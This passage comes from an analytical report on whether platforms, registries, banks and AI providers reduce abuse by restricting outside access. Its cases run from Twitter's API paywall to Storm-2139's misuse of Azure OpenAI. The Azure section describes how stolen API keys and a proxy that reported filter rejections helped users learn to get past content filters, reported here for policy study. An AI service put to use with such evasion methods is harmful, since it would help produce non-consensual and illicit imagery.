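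Resellers with pools of Claude or GPT accounts can get around per-account limits in the same way. Facebook's experience suggests that a provider should look for what the accounts have in common, which it can do without disconnecting legitimate third-party programs.

### Twitter's paywall

Twitter announced in February 2023 that it would end free access to its API. Elon Musk, who had bought the company the previous October and later renamed it X, gave abuse as a reason. He argued that scammers and propagandists were exploiting the API because it was free and had no identity checks, and that charging about $100 a month and verifying users' identities would greatly reduce the abuse. OpenAI's approval rule for routers similarly assumes that people misbehave less when someone knows who they are.

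The change made reading posts in bulk far more expensive. The figures below come from Nieman Lab and from an open letter by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of researchers and journalists, as published by Common Dreams (2023). The Decahose price and the size of the largest new plan are approximate because the letter gives them only as ratios.

| Plan | Posts per month | Price per month |
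|---|---|---|
| Old academic access | 100 million | Free |
| New $100 plan | 10,000 | $100 |
| Old Decahose, a live sample of 10% of all tweets | About 1 billion | About $500 |
| Largest new enterprise plan | About 200 million | $210,000 |

These prices were poorly suited to the problem Musk described. Spammers need to post, and Twitter kept a free plan that let programs post up to 1,500 times a month. Programs can also use the ordinary website much as a person would, without the API. People who needed to read millions of posts, including those who studied spam, faced the steepest price increase.

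### Whether X had fewer fake accounts

In *X under Musk's leadership* (PLOS ONE, 2025), Hickey, Fessler and colleagues examined posts from January 2022 to 9 June 2023, when Musk's time as chief executive ended. To get a general sample of English-language activity, they collected posts containing "thing", "any" or "tell" from random five-minute periods. This gave them 17 million posts. They then thinned the 2022 data to match the sparser 2023 data, which left about 4.7 million posts from 3.1 million accounts.

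The researchers looked for fake accounts by identifying accounts that behaved too much alike. One method linked accounts that had used at least three of the same hashtags in the same order. Another compared what accounts reposted, giving less weight to widely popular posts. A third divided time into half-hour slots and looked for accounts that were active in the same slots unusually often. For the second and third methods, the researchers counted accounts as coordinated if their similarity was in the top 0.1%. The hashtag method found 4,846 accounts, the repost method 3,969 and the timing method 4,374.

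None of these groups posted significantly more or less after Musk's purchase than in the six months before it. The researchers also used Botometer, a tool from Indiana University that scored accounts from 0 (human) to 5 (clearly automated). A hundred random accounts from after the purchase had significantly higher scores than a hundred from before. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers chose random posts and scored the accounts behind them, which gave more weight to accounts that posted often. Bots may therefore have become more numerous without writing a larger share of the posts. Posts promoting cryptocurrencies and stocks, which often come from spammers, had been declining before the purchase and rose afterwards.

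*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found higher bot scores, but it covered only two months on either side of the purchase. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain considered the later study's longer period an improvement.

Hickey and colleagues were testing the effect of Musk's purchase, so their results don't prove that the paywall failed. Most of the company's staff left after he took over, including many who worked on trust and safety. X disbanded its advisory council on safety and reinstated accounts it had banned for promoting hate, and many users moved to other platforms. The paywall could have reduced fake activity while the staff cuts increased it. The researchers say they cannot attribute the patterns they found to any particular policy.

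The dates also make it hard to see an effect. The period after the purchase has 194 days, excluding December, for which the data were incomplete. Twitter published its new prices around the end of March, so at most about 70 of those days came after the announcement. If the paywall had immediately halved the posts from coordinated accounts, the average for the whole period would have fallen by less than a fifth, which a study like this could easily miss. The comparison also seems to include only accounts that posted in both periods. If so, it leaves out accounts that Twitter banned soon after the purchase and accounts that spammers created later.

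The study is therefore good evidence that Musk did not keep his promise to "defeat the spam bots", but only weak evidence about the paywall's effect. The closure also weakened the study, because X cut off the researchers' API access partway through and their sample shrank from 25 minutes of posts a day to five.

### Reddit's prices

In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would charge for heavy use of its API. Its stated reason was mainly that AI companies had been training language models on its users' comments for free, which had little to do with abuse. According to *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter et al., 2025), from 1 July programs that logged in could make 100 requests a minute for free, and heavier users could buy more at $0.24 per thousand. Apollo, a third-party app with about 900,000 daily users, and several other apps shut down because they couldn't afford this.

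In May, Reddit had already cut off Pushshift, an archive of its posts that researchers and moderators used. It later let approved moderators use Pushshift again, but not researchers in general.

Waltenberger and colleagues followed 9,125 people who had posted in forums devoted to six of the outside apps. The number active on an average day fell by 22% between the spring and the autumn of 2023, while Reddit's overall activity did not visibly change. Some of that fall was presumably ordinary turnover, since about six of these people a day made their last post even before the shutdown. Nearly four-fifths stayed, and anyone who kept using Reddit on a phone had to switch to its website or official app.

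Most of the affected users moved to a route that Reddit controlled, which is somewhat encouraging for an AI company that blocks outside harnesses. But those users wanted Reddit's conversations, which no other site had, whereas someone who loses access to Claude can get similar work from GPT or Gemini. The study also did not measure abuse, and a spammer may respond differently from someone who is fond of a particular app.

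Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, collected the full histories of 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots. The bots' new submissions fell almost to zero just after 1 July 2023, then partly recovered before declining again. However, the number of active bots had been falling since early 2022, more than a year before Reddit announced its new API prices, so the 2023 drop alone doesn't show that the prices drove the bots away.

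Most of these bots were also harmless or useful. Sun and colleagues found them through lists on which users rate bots as good or bad, and they expect that malicious bots often delete their accounts before collecting enough votes to be included. Bots that pass as human would not be on the lists. The researchers therefore warn against reading the decline as evidence that Reddit has less automation. The study shows that the closure temporarily silenced openly automated accounts, but not what happened to other bots.

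Volunteers do much of the moderation on Reddit, so they also detect much of the abuse. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), many moderators relied on the outside apps for tools that the official app lacked. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) reports that almost 7,000 communities, including some of the largest, went private on 12 June in protest. Reddit replaced moderators of large communities who refused to reopen them.

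It is unclear how much abuse got through as a result. AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation bot, kept running, and it now posts about ten times as much as all the bots in Sun and colleagues' sample combined. The researchers think that relying on a single official system may make moderation more consistent but also more vulnerable to failures and attacks.

### CrowdTangle and the loss of outside detectors

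Meta's CrowdTangle tool showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Journalists and researchers used it to trace false stories and the pages that promoted them. Meta closed it in August 2024 and directed researchers to a new tool, the Meta Content Library, which it described as more complete and better suited to new regulations. Access requires an application, and most commercial news organisations do not qualify.

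Nobody could post through CrowdTangle, so closing it could not have stopped spam directly. Closing it also gave Meta no new information, because Meta already had all the data. At best, the closure made it harder for propagandists to study what spreads. There seems to be no study of whether abuse on Facebook changed afterwards, and CrowdTangle was one of the tools researchers would have used to measure that.

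Twitter had the same problem. *Social Bots* (2023), a review of methods for finding automated accounts, notes that these methods depend on the platform's API and that the end of free access halted studies of spammers and bots. One of the tools lost was Botometer, a bot detector that Musk had cited when arguing about how many bots Twitter had. A researcher told Columbia Journalism Review that it was effectively defunct by December 2023 (*What happened to academic research on Twitter?*, 2023).

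Estimates of the number of projects affected fell as the evidence improved. When Twitter announced the change, Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research urges Twitter to keep API free* predicted that it would disrupt thousands of projects. In the coalition's questionnaire, run before the new prices took effect, researchers named over 250 projects at risk. A later survey of 167 researchers, reported by Columbia Journalism Review, found that just over 100 projects had actually been cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms. Many of the researchers who moved chose Reddit, which had just raised its own prices. The people who answered probably had the most to complain about, so the surveys cannot show what share of all Twitter research ended.

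Some researchers were also afraid of being sued. In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. Sheila Dang of Reuters reported that 104 of the 167 researchers in the survey named legal action as a concern. This fear may have discouraged researchers from collecting posts in other ways, such as copying them from the public website.

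The full effect took time to appear. According to notes on *RIP Twitter API*, a study of the research that the API had made possible, much of the work published in 2024 still used data from before the shutdown. A count of publications a year later could therefore have suggested that little had changed.

The platforms themselves may still have detected abuse as well as before. Their staff could still see every post, along with login records that outsiders never had. Charging for access may even have helped them, because paying developers leave billing details. But the platforms did not publish figures that would show an improvement, and the closures cut off many of the outsiders who could have checked.

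### Access under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of the data that the platforms took away. The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visits each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit and ChatGPT to this group, classing ChatGPT as a search engine.

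Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, describes two ways to get data under Article 40 of the law. For public data, such as posts that anyone can see, researchers apply directly to the platform. For data that only the platform holds, they apply to a national regulator, which checks the researchers and the project before requesting the data for them. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. They must also show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, and publish their results for free.

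The second route could provide much better evidence than the old APIs did. A researcher could ask how many accounts a platform removed each week and which programs those accounts used to post. Researchers would need this information to find out whether closing an API reduced abuse.

The EU's procedure for giving vetted researchers access to platform data has been running since October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026), but none had led to access by then (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In September, regulators had still not approved any, according to notes on a conference talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

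Part of the delay comes from the procedure. Researchers who want to compare platforms need a separate application for each one, and the Irish regulator makes the final decision on most applications because most large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in *If at first you don't succeed* how regulators rejected their request, and offer advice to other applicants.

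The route to public data has been open for longer, but platforms handle it unevenly. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, found inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data in the route's first year. Tech Policy Press' *The future of platform research depends on collective action* reports that, in one case, X demanded more documents than the law requires, then refused a request for data on election narratives. The Commission has since fined X, partly for breaching its obligations on public data.

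Boutopoulou (2026) argues in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that the loss of Twitter's academic API and CrowdTangle has left British researchers poorly placed to judge whether new protections for teenagers work. She was also the lead author of a report by a British expert group. According to Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, the report found that researchers still face significant barriers.

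This kind of legal right is also a poor substitute for a working detector. Botometer could score an account within moments because it had a live connection to Twitter. A project that waits a year for a dataset can explain how an influence campaign worked, but can't help stop it while it is running.

### Data about people and access to a tool

The comparison with AI companies has limits, because the platforms were mostly closing access to data about other people. Once an app has copied a profile, the platform can't track or retrieve the copy, so the only safe time to act is before the app connects. An AI company sells the use of a tool and can stop serving a customer at any time, so it has less need to close an access route to control how people use it. Distillation is the main exception, since a rival can keep the answers it has collected.

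The fake-like networks are a closer match, because their operators abused the ability to act through Facebook. Facebook's most useful measures against them were limits on suspicious traffic, which it could apply without closing the apps.

Outsiders also can't search for misuse of AI models as they could on social media, because prompts are private. Social media posts are public, so a researcher with API access could find a network of fake accounts that the platform had missed. Closing a route to an AI model therefore doesn't take data away from outside researchers, as Twitter's paywall did, but it can cut out the only other party that sees the traffic, the company that runs the router or gateway.

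## What hosting, domain and cloud enforcement achieved

Hosting companies, domain registries and banks have also cut off customers who caused harm. The effects are easier to measure than on social platforms, because anyone who runs a mail server can count spam without help from the company that cut the customers off. Most of the studies measured how much abuse remained, not how well anyone detected it, so they are mainly evidence about whether abuse moved elsewhere.

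### The disconnection of McColo

McColo was a Californian company that rented out servers. Some customers used them to control botnets, networks of infected computers that send spam without their owners' knowledge. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that complaints to McColo achieved nothing. The two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off on 11 November 2008, after seeing the findings of a Washington Post investigation. Six large botnets lost contact with their controllers.

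Spam fell immediately after McColo was disconnected, and Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, saw about 60% fewer delivery attempts. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus thinks the lowest came from companies that counted only the spam that got past their blocklists. The disconnection was almost certainly the cause, because McColo's bots started sending spam again when it briefly got back online through another network.

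The drop in spam did not last. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) reported that two weeks after the shutdown, one security company put spam at less than half its earlier level and another put it at about two-thirds. Google figures in Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) showed that spam had fully recovered by the second half of March 2009. Digital Trends reported that the spammers had redesigned their control systems so that losing one host would not disable them again.

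If spam fell by 60% and then rose back to its old level at a steady rate over 19 weeks, the shutdown prevented roughly 5.7 weeks' worth of spam (0.6 × 19 / 2). That is a good result from disconnecting one company, but it was a one-off gain.

The shutdown also made some spam filters less useful. Clayton studied seven weeks of mail to a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. For some customers, the provider rejected any message sent to an address that did not exist. This check stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days before the shutdown, but only about 50,000 a day afterwards. Messages from blacklisted senders also fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole. The botnets had been sending the spam that was easiest to catch, so a smaller share of the remaining spam was easy to catch.

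The same could happen to an AI provider. If closing a route drives away the clumsiest misusers, the provider's recall may fall even though there is less misuse. In an earlier example, recall rose because misusers had moved out of sight. A change in recall in either direction is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of total misuse.

### Identity checks for Chinese domain names

Spammers need web addresses for victims to click on. For much of 2007 and 2008, an address ending in .cn cost one yuan, or about 15 US cents, and buyers needed few documents. On 14 December 2009, CNNIC, the .cn registry, began to require paper applications. These included a photocopy of the buyer's identification, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*. The lowest price also rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

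Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) measured the effect in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*. They collected web addresses from spam sent between mid-November 2009 and mid-March 2010, and looked up the registration dates of 1,000 chosen at random. Spammers almost completely stopped registering .cn addresses within days. From mid-January they were registering nearly as many Russian .ru addresses as they had .cn addresses before.

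The addresses in the spam itself changed more slowly, because spammers had stockpiled .cn addresses that the new rules did not cancel. They used up the stockpile over about six weeks, then switched to .ru within a week in late January. The total volume of spam did not change, so *d* in the displacement formula was close to 1.

From the registry's side, the policy looked like a success. *Evolution of .CN Registrations*, published by CENTR, an association of domain registries, describes a sharp drop in abuse that helped .cn become a trusted ending. The number of .cn addresses fell below four million, which the account attributes mainly to the loss of illicit ones, and began to recover in 2011. Both this finding and that of Liu and colleagues can be true, because the registry looked only at .cn while they looked at spam everywhere. An AI company that counts misuse only on its own service could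 likewise mistake a drop there for a drop overall.

Liu and colleagues can't separate the effect of the identity checks from that of the price rise, because both came in together. They attribute much of the combined effect to price, noting that spammers moved to the next cheapest domain ending. The study is therefore weak evidence that identity checks alone drive abusers away.

Liu and colleagues also examined a narrower measure. In September 2010 eNom, a large seller of domain names, agreed to act on reports from LegitScript, a company that checks whether online pharmacies are legal. Of the 14,286 pharmacy addresses the researchers had listed from spam, 1,223 came from eNom. eNom suspended 825 of these (67%), though perhaps not all because of LegitScript. The owners moved another 151 to other sellers, and 190 stayed active.

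These suspensions hurt the pharmacies more than China's rule had hurt spammers, because the owners lost addresses they had already paid for and advertised. But eNom had sold only 9% of the pharmacy addresses on the list, and it acted slowly. Most of the suspensions came on 22 December, at least seven weeks after the researchers finished collecting the spam, whereas addresses advertised by one well-studied botnet had stayed in use for less than six days on average.

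### Banks as a choke point

Spam that sells things also depends on payments. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) looked for the part of this business that would be hardest to replace. The researchers gathered nearly a billion links from three months of spam, visited the sites and grouped them by the sales programme behind each shop. These programmes supplied the websites, took the payments and paid spammers a commission. The researchers then placed more than 100 orders with prepaid Visa cards to find out which banks received the money.

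Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. This figure assumes that all the shops in a programme used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the test purchases. Domain sales were also concentrated, and one Russian company sold almost 40% of the advertised addresses. But a spammer could replace an address in minutes for about a dollar, whereas opening a new merchant account took days or weeks.

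Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines, and a seller whose account closed could also lose that money. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tested whether this made payments a good target. They followed 40 sales programmes for two years as owners of counterfeited brands began to complain to Visa and Mastercard. A brand owner would place a test order, find out which bank received the payment, and ask the card network to make that bank act.

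Nearly all the accounts that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The table compares what happened after accounts with and without complaints went out of use.

| Next test purchase from the same programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

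Complaints usually forced a programme to find another bank but did not stop it from selling. The exception was counterfeit software, where purchases stopped succeeding after 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 without. These numbers are small, but messages on the sellers' forums suggest the same, and one participant wrote that all the counterfeit software programmes had closed. A large software maker had pursued every programme and complained again whenever one opened a new account. The campaign against pharmacies was less thorough, and most of them kept operating.

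The sellers also adapted. In 2010, pharmacies labelled about 90% of their card transactions correctly, but by the end of the study they were disguising about 70% as sales of other goods, such as cosmetics and groceries. Some demanded photo identification from buyers to keep investigators out, which drove away real customers. One affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

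An AI provider could use test purchases to investigate unauthorised resellers. It could buy access from a reseller, send a distinctive prompt and see which account it came through. Payment pressure would be less useful against someone who misuses a model without selling anything, because they would have no merchant account to close.

### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies usually do not read what customers run on their servers, but their abuse teams can act on complaints, as McColo's suppliers and eNom did, and on account records. A payment card shared by several unrelated accounts, or a sudden jump in a bill, is worth investigating whatever the customer is running. Cloud companies do not seem to have published how much abuse they catch through billing, or how many honest customers they flag by mistake.

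Complaints are likely to work less well for AI, because a person who receives a scam message usually can't tell which model wrote it and so doesn't know where to complain. With spam, the recipient can see the web address being advertised and trace it to the company that sold the address.

Microsoft's AI service on Azure checks content, which can matter more than knowing the customer when someone else is using that customer's credentials. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used API keys stolen from several American companies. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected credentials that customers had exposed in public sources, then resold access with instructions for making illicit content.

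The group's app, de3u, gave users a simple page for requesting pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E. The group's proxy server then added a stolen key and other account details to each request and passed it to Azure. The app also reported when Azure's filters had rejected a prompt, which helped the group learn how to get around them. People used the software to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

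Azure already had many of the controls that an access restriction is supposed to provide. Customers had to give accurate names and contact details, and Microsoft offered the AI service only to those who met its criteria. But the abusers used stolen keys, which were under the victims' names. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that customers' keys were being used to generate prohibited content, and it learned that the keys were stolen only after investigating.

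Reviewers who treat verification as a sign of innocence can miss misuse by people with stolen keys. Suppose a provider has 100 misusers and its classifiers flag 90 of them, but 30 of the 90 are using keys stolen from verified businesses. If reviewers clear every flag on a verified business account, the share of misusers the provider catches falls from 90% to 60%. Verification still helps the provider contact the victim. When Microsoft confirms abuse on Azure, it normally emails the customer, who can then cancel a stolen key.

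Content checks would have missed some of the group's customers. Microsoft's complaint includes three people who used the stolen access but did not appear to generate anything prohibited, so Microsoft could find them only by investigating the theft. And if the stolen key belongs to a customer that Microsoft has allowed to switch off abuse monitoring, Azure does not store the prompts for anyone to review.

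Microsoft sued in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website that the group relied on. Members began to blame one another, and some sent Microsoft's lawyers information about the others. Microsoft treats this reaction as evidence that legal action disrupts and deters such groups, but it has not published figures on abuse before and after the seizure. Several defendants had software for accessing other companies' AI services, and one apparently had stolen Google keys, so losing access to Azure may not have stopped them.

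Criminals can also get verified accounts of their own. internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* describes a group accused of selling certificates that make malicious software look trustworthy. The group used shell companies and forged government IDs to pass identity checks, and created more than 580 fraudulent accounts with Microsoft. Microsoft revoked more than 200 of the certificates in October 2025, but the group carried on. In May 2026 a court ordered a domain seller and a hosting company to block the group's access to one of its web addresses.

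### American identity rules for cloud customers

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) has proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the rule would cover companies that rent out servers, storage and networking, and their foreign resellers. They would have to keep records and report some transactions in which a foreign customer could be training a powerful AI model.

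The rule does not appear to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 post by a company that sells identity checks, describes the final version as still pending and notes that it would give cloud companies a year to comply.

The proposed rule would have done little against Storm-2139, whose stolen keys belonged to American companies. It could be more useful against people who leave a restricted model and rent servers to run an open-weight one. A cloud company that knew who they were could help the police after an attack, but it might not know that an attack was being prepared, because verifying a customer does not involve monitoring what the customer's model does.

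A different American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to prevent companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions.

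Under the November rule, data centres will have to learn more about who owns their customers, as Anthropic must under its own ownership rule. This could affect displacement by making it harder for some Chinese companies to rent the hardware for large models. The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured this effect, and it does not cover fraudsters in places such as London or Lagos.

### When enforcement lasted

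The measured cases differ in how easily abusers could find a substitute, what it cost them to start again, and how many companies took part.

| Case | Substitutes | Cost of starting again | Who acted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo | Many other hosts | Redesigning the control systems | Two internet carriers | Spam recovered in about four months |
| .cn rules | About 270 other endings | A cheap new address | One registry | Spammers moved to .ru |
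| eNom | About 1,000 other sellers | A new address, plus the investment in the old one | One seller and one outside checker | eNom suspended most of the reported type of address, but had only 9% of them |
| Payments for counterfeit software | A few willing banks | Weeks of work and lost deposits | A software maker, card networks and banks | Many sellers apparently closed |

People who misuse AI have more substitutes for some tasks than for others. Someone writing scam messages can choose from dozens of models, including free ones, so a restriction by one company will probably work much like the .cn rules. Only a few companies offer the best models for hacking, so a restriction on those could have a real effect if the other leading companies impose similar ones, at least until open-weight models catch up.

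Most misusers can easily start again by opening an account with a new email address, finding a key that a company has left in public code, or paying a reseller a few dollars. The operator of the biological research platform that Anthropic banned was back within days.

An approved intermediary has more to lose. If OpenAI withdraws its approval, a router loses part of its business, much as a seller of counterfeit software loses the money its bank is holding. The approval rule therefore gives routers a good reason to monitor their users, but it deters the users themselves much less unless routers share information about the people they ban.

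Coordination is also weaker in AI than in payments. Visa and Mastercard can fine any bank in their networks, so a complaint from an American company could get an account in Latvia closed. AI companies share some information about misusers, but no organisation has comparable power over all of them. OpenAI can require its approved partners to coordinate, but not companies that sell only other models.

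Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it, and two of the counterfeit software programmes exploited this. They removed the complaining company's products, went on selling other companies' software, and kept their banks. A router that loses OpenAI's approval could similarly drop GPT and keep serving the same customers with Claude, Gemini and open-weight models.

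## How security claims fared in disputes over outside products

AT&T, Apple, Amazon and Meta have each blocked an outside product and given a technical or security reason. None of these disputes was about catching people who misuse AI, so they can't show whether a restriction improves monitoring. But a court or regulator examined the claimed harm in three of them, which nobody seems to have done for Anthropic's or OpenAI's restrictions.

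### AT&T's ban on outside equipment

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T let customers attach only its own equipment to its phone lines. The rule was in AT&T's tariff, its published terms of service, and AT&T could disconnect a customer who broke it. AT&T argued that it had to control every part of the network because it was responsible for the whole.

The ban covered even the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the call. In 1955 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, accepted that the cup impaired service because it muffled the speaker's voice. An appeals court reversed the decision the next year, holding that customers may use their phones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

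The Carterfone was a more serious test. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold about 3,500 of the devices between 1959 and 1966 to people who worked out of reach of a phone line. An operator dialled the call and placed the handset in the Carterfone's cradle. The device passed the sound to a two-way radio and switched on the transmitter whenever the person on the phone spoke. It had no wired connection to the network, but AT&T told customers that using it violated the tariff.

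In June 1968 the FCC found that the Carterfone did not harm the telephone system. It struck down the ban on outside devices because the ban covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. It invited the phone companies to propose rules against devices that did cause harm.

AT&T then allowed outside equipment, but only behind a protective device that it supplied for a monthly fee. In 1970 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that uncontrolled connections could do damage, for example by putting dangerous voltages on the line. The panel thought that either AT&T's protective devices or a programme of technical standards and certification could prevent this. The FCC chose certification in 1975, and it took full effect in 1977, after the phone companies had lost in court. A manufacturer could register a product by showing that it met published limits, and customers could then plug it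 straight into the wall.

AT&T was therefore right that outside equipment could be dangerous, but wrong that only AT&T could make it safe. Certification also meant that AT&T, which sold competing telephones, no longer decided which equipment could be connected.

The FCC's rules defined harm narrowly as electrical hazards to phone company staff, damage to the company's equipment, malfunctions in its billing equipment, and worse service for people who were not on the call. Lost equipment sales did not count. AI companies' terms of service often treat fraud and weapons work together with distillation, heavy use and lost subscriptions. A company that had to write a list like the FCC's would need to separate the two groups.

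AT&T was a regulated monopoly with a duty to serve the public. Anthropic and OpenAI are neither, so *Carterfone* does not bind them.

### Apple and Beeper Mini

The dispute most like Anthropic's block on outside harnesses was over Beeper Mini, an Android app launched on 5 December 2023 that let people without an iPhone use iMessage, Apple's messaging service. Apple's servers normally accept only Apple devices, so Beeper Mini sent registration data that made an Android phone look like an Apple device, much as OpenCode later presented itself as Claude Code.

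Apple blocked Beeper Mini within three days. It said that Beeper's techniques relied on fake credentials and created serious risks for users, including exposed metadata, spam and phishing. Beeper replied that it had made conversations safer. Texts between iPhones and Android phones normally went by SMS, which phone companies could read because it has no end-to-end encryption. Beeper Mini encrypted them end to end. Beeper also offered to let independent researchers audit its code, and to mark its messages so that Apple could filter them. Apple blocked one workaround after another, and Beeper gave up later that month.

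Both companies were partly right. Beeper's servers kept a connection to Apple's notification system open while the app was closed, so they could detect that a message had arrived but could not read it. Apple's spam argument is also plausible. If a spammer needs an Apple device to send iMessages, Apple can make spam expensive by banning the device. Software that imitates devices removes that expense. But Apple published no figures on spam sent through Beeper Mini, and three days was too short to show whether the app would attract spammers.

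The block also left the affected conversations less private. In September 2024 Apple added RCS, a newer standard for texting between iPhones and Android phones, but at first those texts were not end-to-end encrypted. Apple may have protected iMessage as a whole while exposing the people who had been using Beeper Mini, a harm that a company would overlook if it counted only threats to its own system.

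Apple has a stronger case for controlling the client than Anthropic would, because Apple can't read iMessages and so depends heavily on signals such as the device and the sending pattern. Anthropic receives every prompt that an outside harness sends, so it loses much less by not controlling the client. Its position is closer to Apple's for customers with zero data retention.

No court appears to have ruled on Apple's block, though the U.S. Justice Department cited the block in its March 2024 antitrust suit against the company.

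### Whether an AI agent must identify itself

Perplexity, an AI search company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Its optional Assistant can shop for the user by taking screenshots of the page, sending them to Perplexity's servers and receiving instructions on where to click. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store.

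The two companies disagreed mainly about the user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. A string that revealed when the Assistant was active would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to send one. The companies also dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a trial judge sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explained that, under the ruling, an agent could break the law even with the account holder's permission if the website had forbidden the agent's access. The order never took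 effect, because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The user's own browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon's servers, so the user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant as a tool. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

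Amazon's security evidence did not persuade the court either. Amazon said that several security researchers had confirmed the risks, but according to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce them. Only one of the risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Perplexity also said it had fixed the problems. Smith accepted that the declaration gave some support to the claim that the Assistant could create security risks, but called the evidence limited. Amazon also complained that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, which is a concern about sales and service rather than security.

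Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon called the Assistant "uniquely reckless". The court rejected the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the August ruling still stands.

The ruling does not establish that an agent may hide that it is an agent. Smith limited it to the meaning of "access" on the facts before the court, and noted that Amazon can still regulate its store through its terms of service, which can be powerful. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that LinkedIn failed to use the hacking law to stop a company called hiQ from copying public profiles, but a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages for LinkedIn and a permanent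 injunction. Anthropic and OpenAI already rely on contracts and technical blocks, so the Perplexity ruling leaves their restrictions in place.

Where a product connects from may matter more if an AI company goes to court. A harness such as OpenCode usually contacts the model's servers from the user's computer, as Comet contacts Amazon's. A router contacts them from its own servers. Ropes & Gray thinks courts could treat products with direct server-to-server contact differently. If so, a provider would have a better claim under the hacking law against an unauthorised router than against the maker of a harness. That would roughly match the monitoring problem, since a router hides individual users from the provider and a harness on a personal subscription does not.

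The dispute also shows why developers disguise their programs. Amazon sells its own AI shopping tools, and Perplexity had good reason to expect that Amazon would block the Assistant if it were honestly labeled. A company that blocks every outside program that identifies itself encourages developers to imitate the official client, and then loses the information the label was supposed to provide. Labels help monitoring only if developers can expect honestly labeled programs to stay connected.

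In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman said that companies that run servers need the power to repel hostile attacks but will claim more of it than they need.

### WhatsApp's exclusion of other chatbots

Meta owns WhatsApp and offers its own chatbot, Meta AI, in the app. In October 2025 it changed the terms of WhatsApp's business interface to bar other companies from using it to offer general-purpose AI assistants. Meta said the interface was for businesses to talk to their customers, and that the assistants strained systems it had not designed for them.

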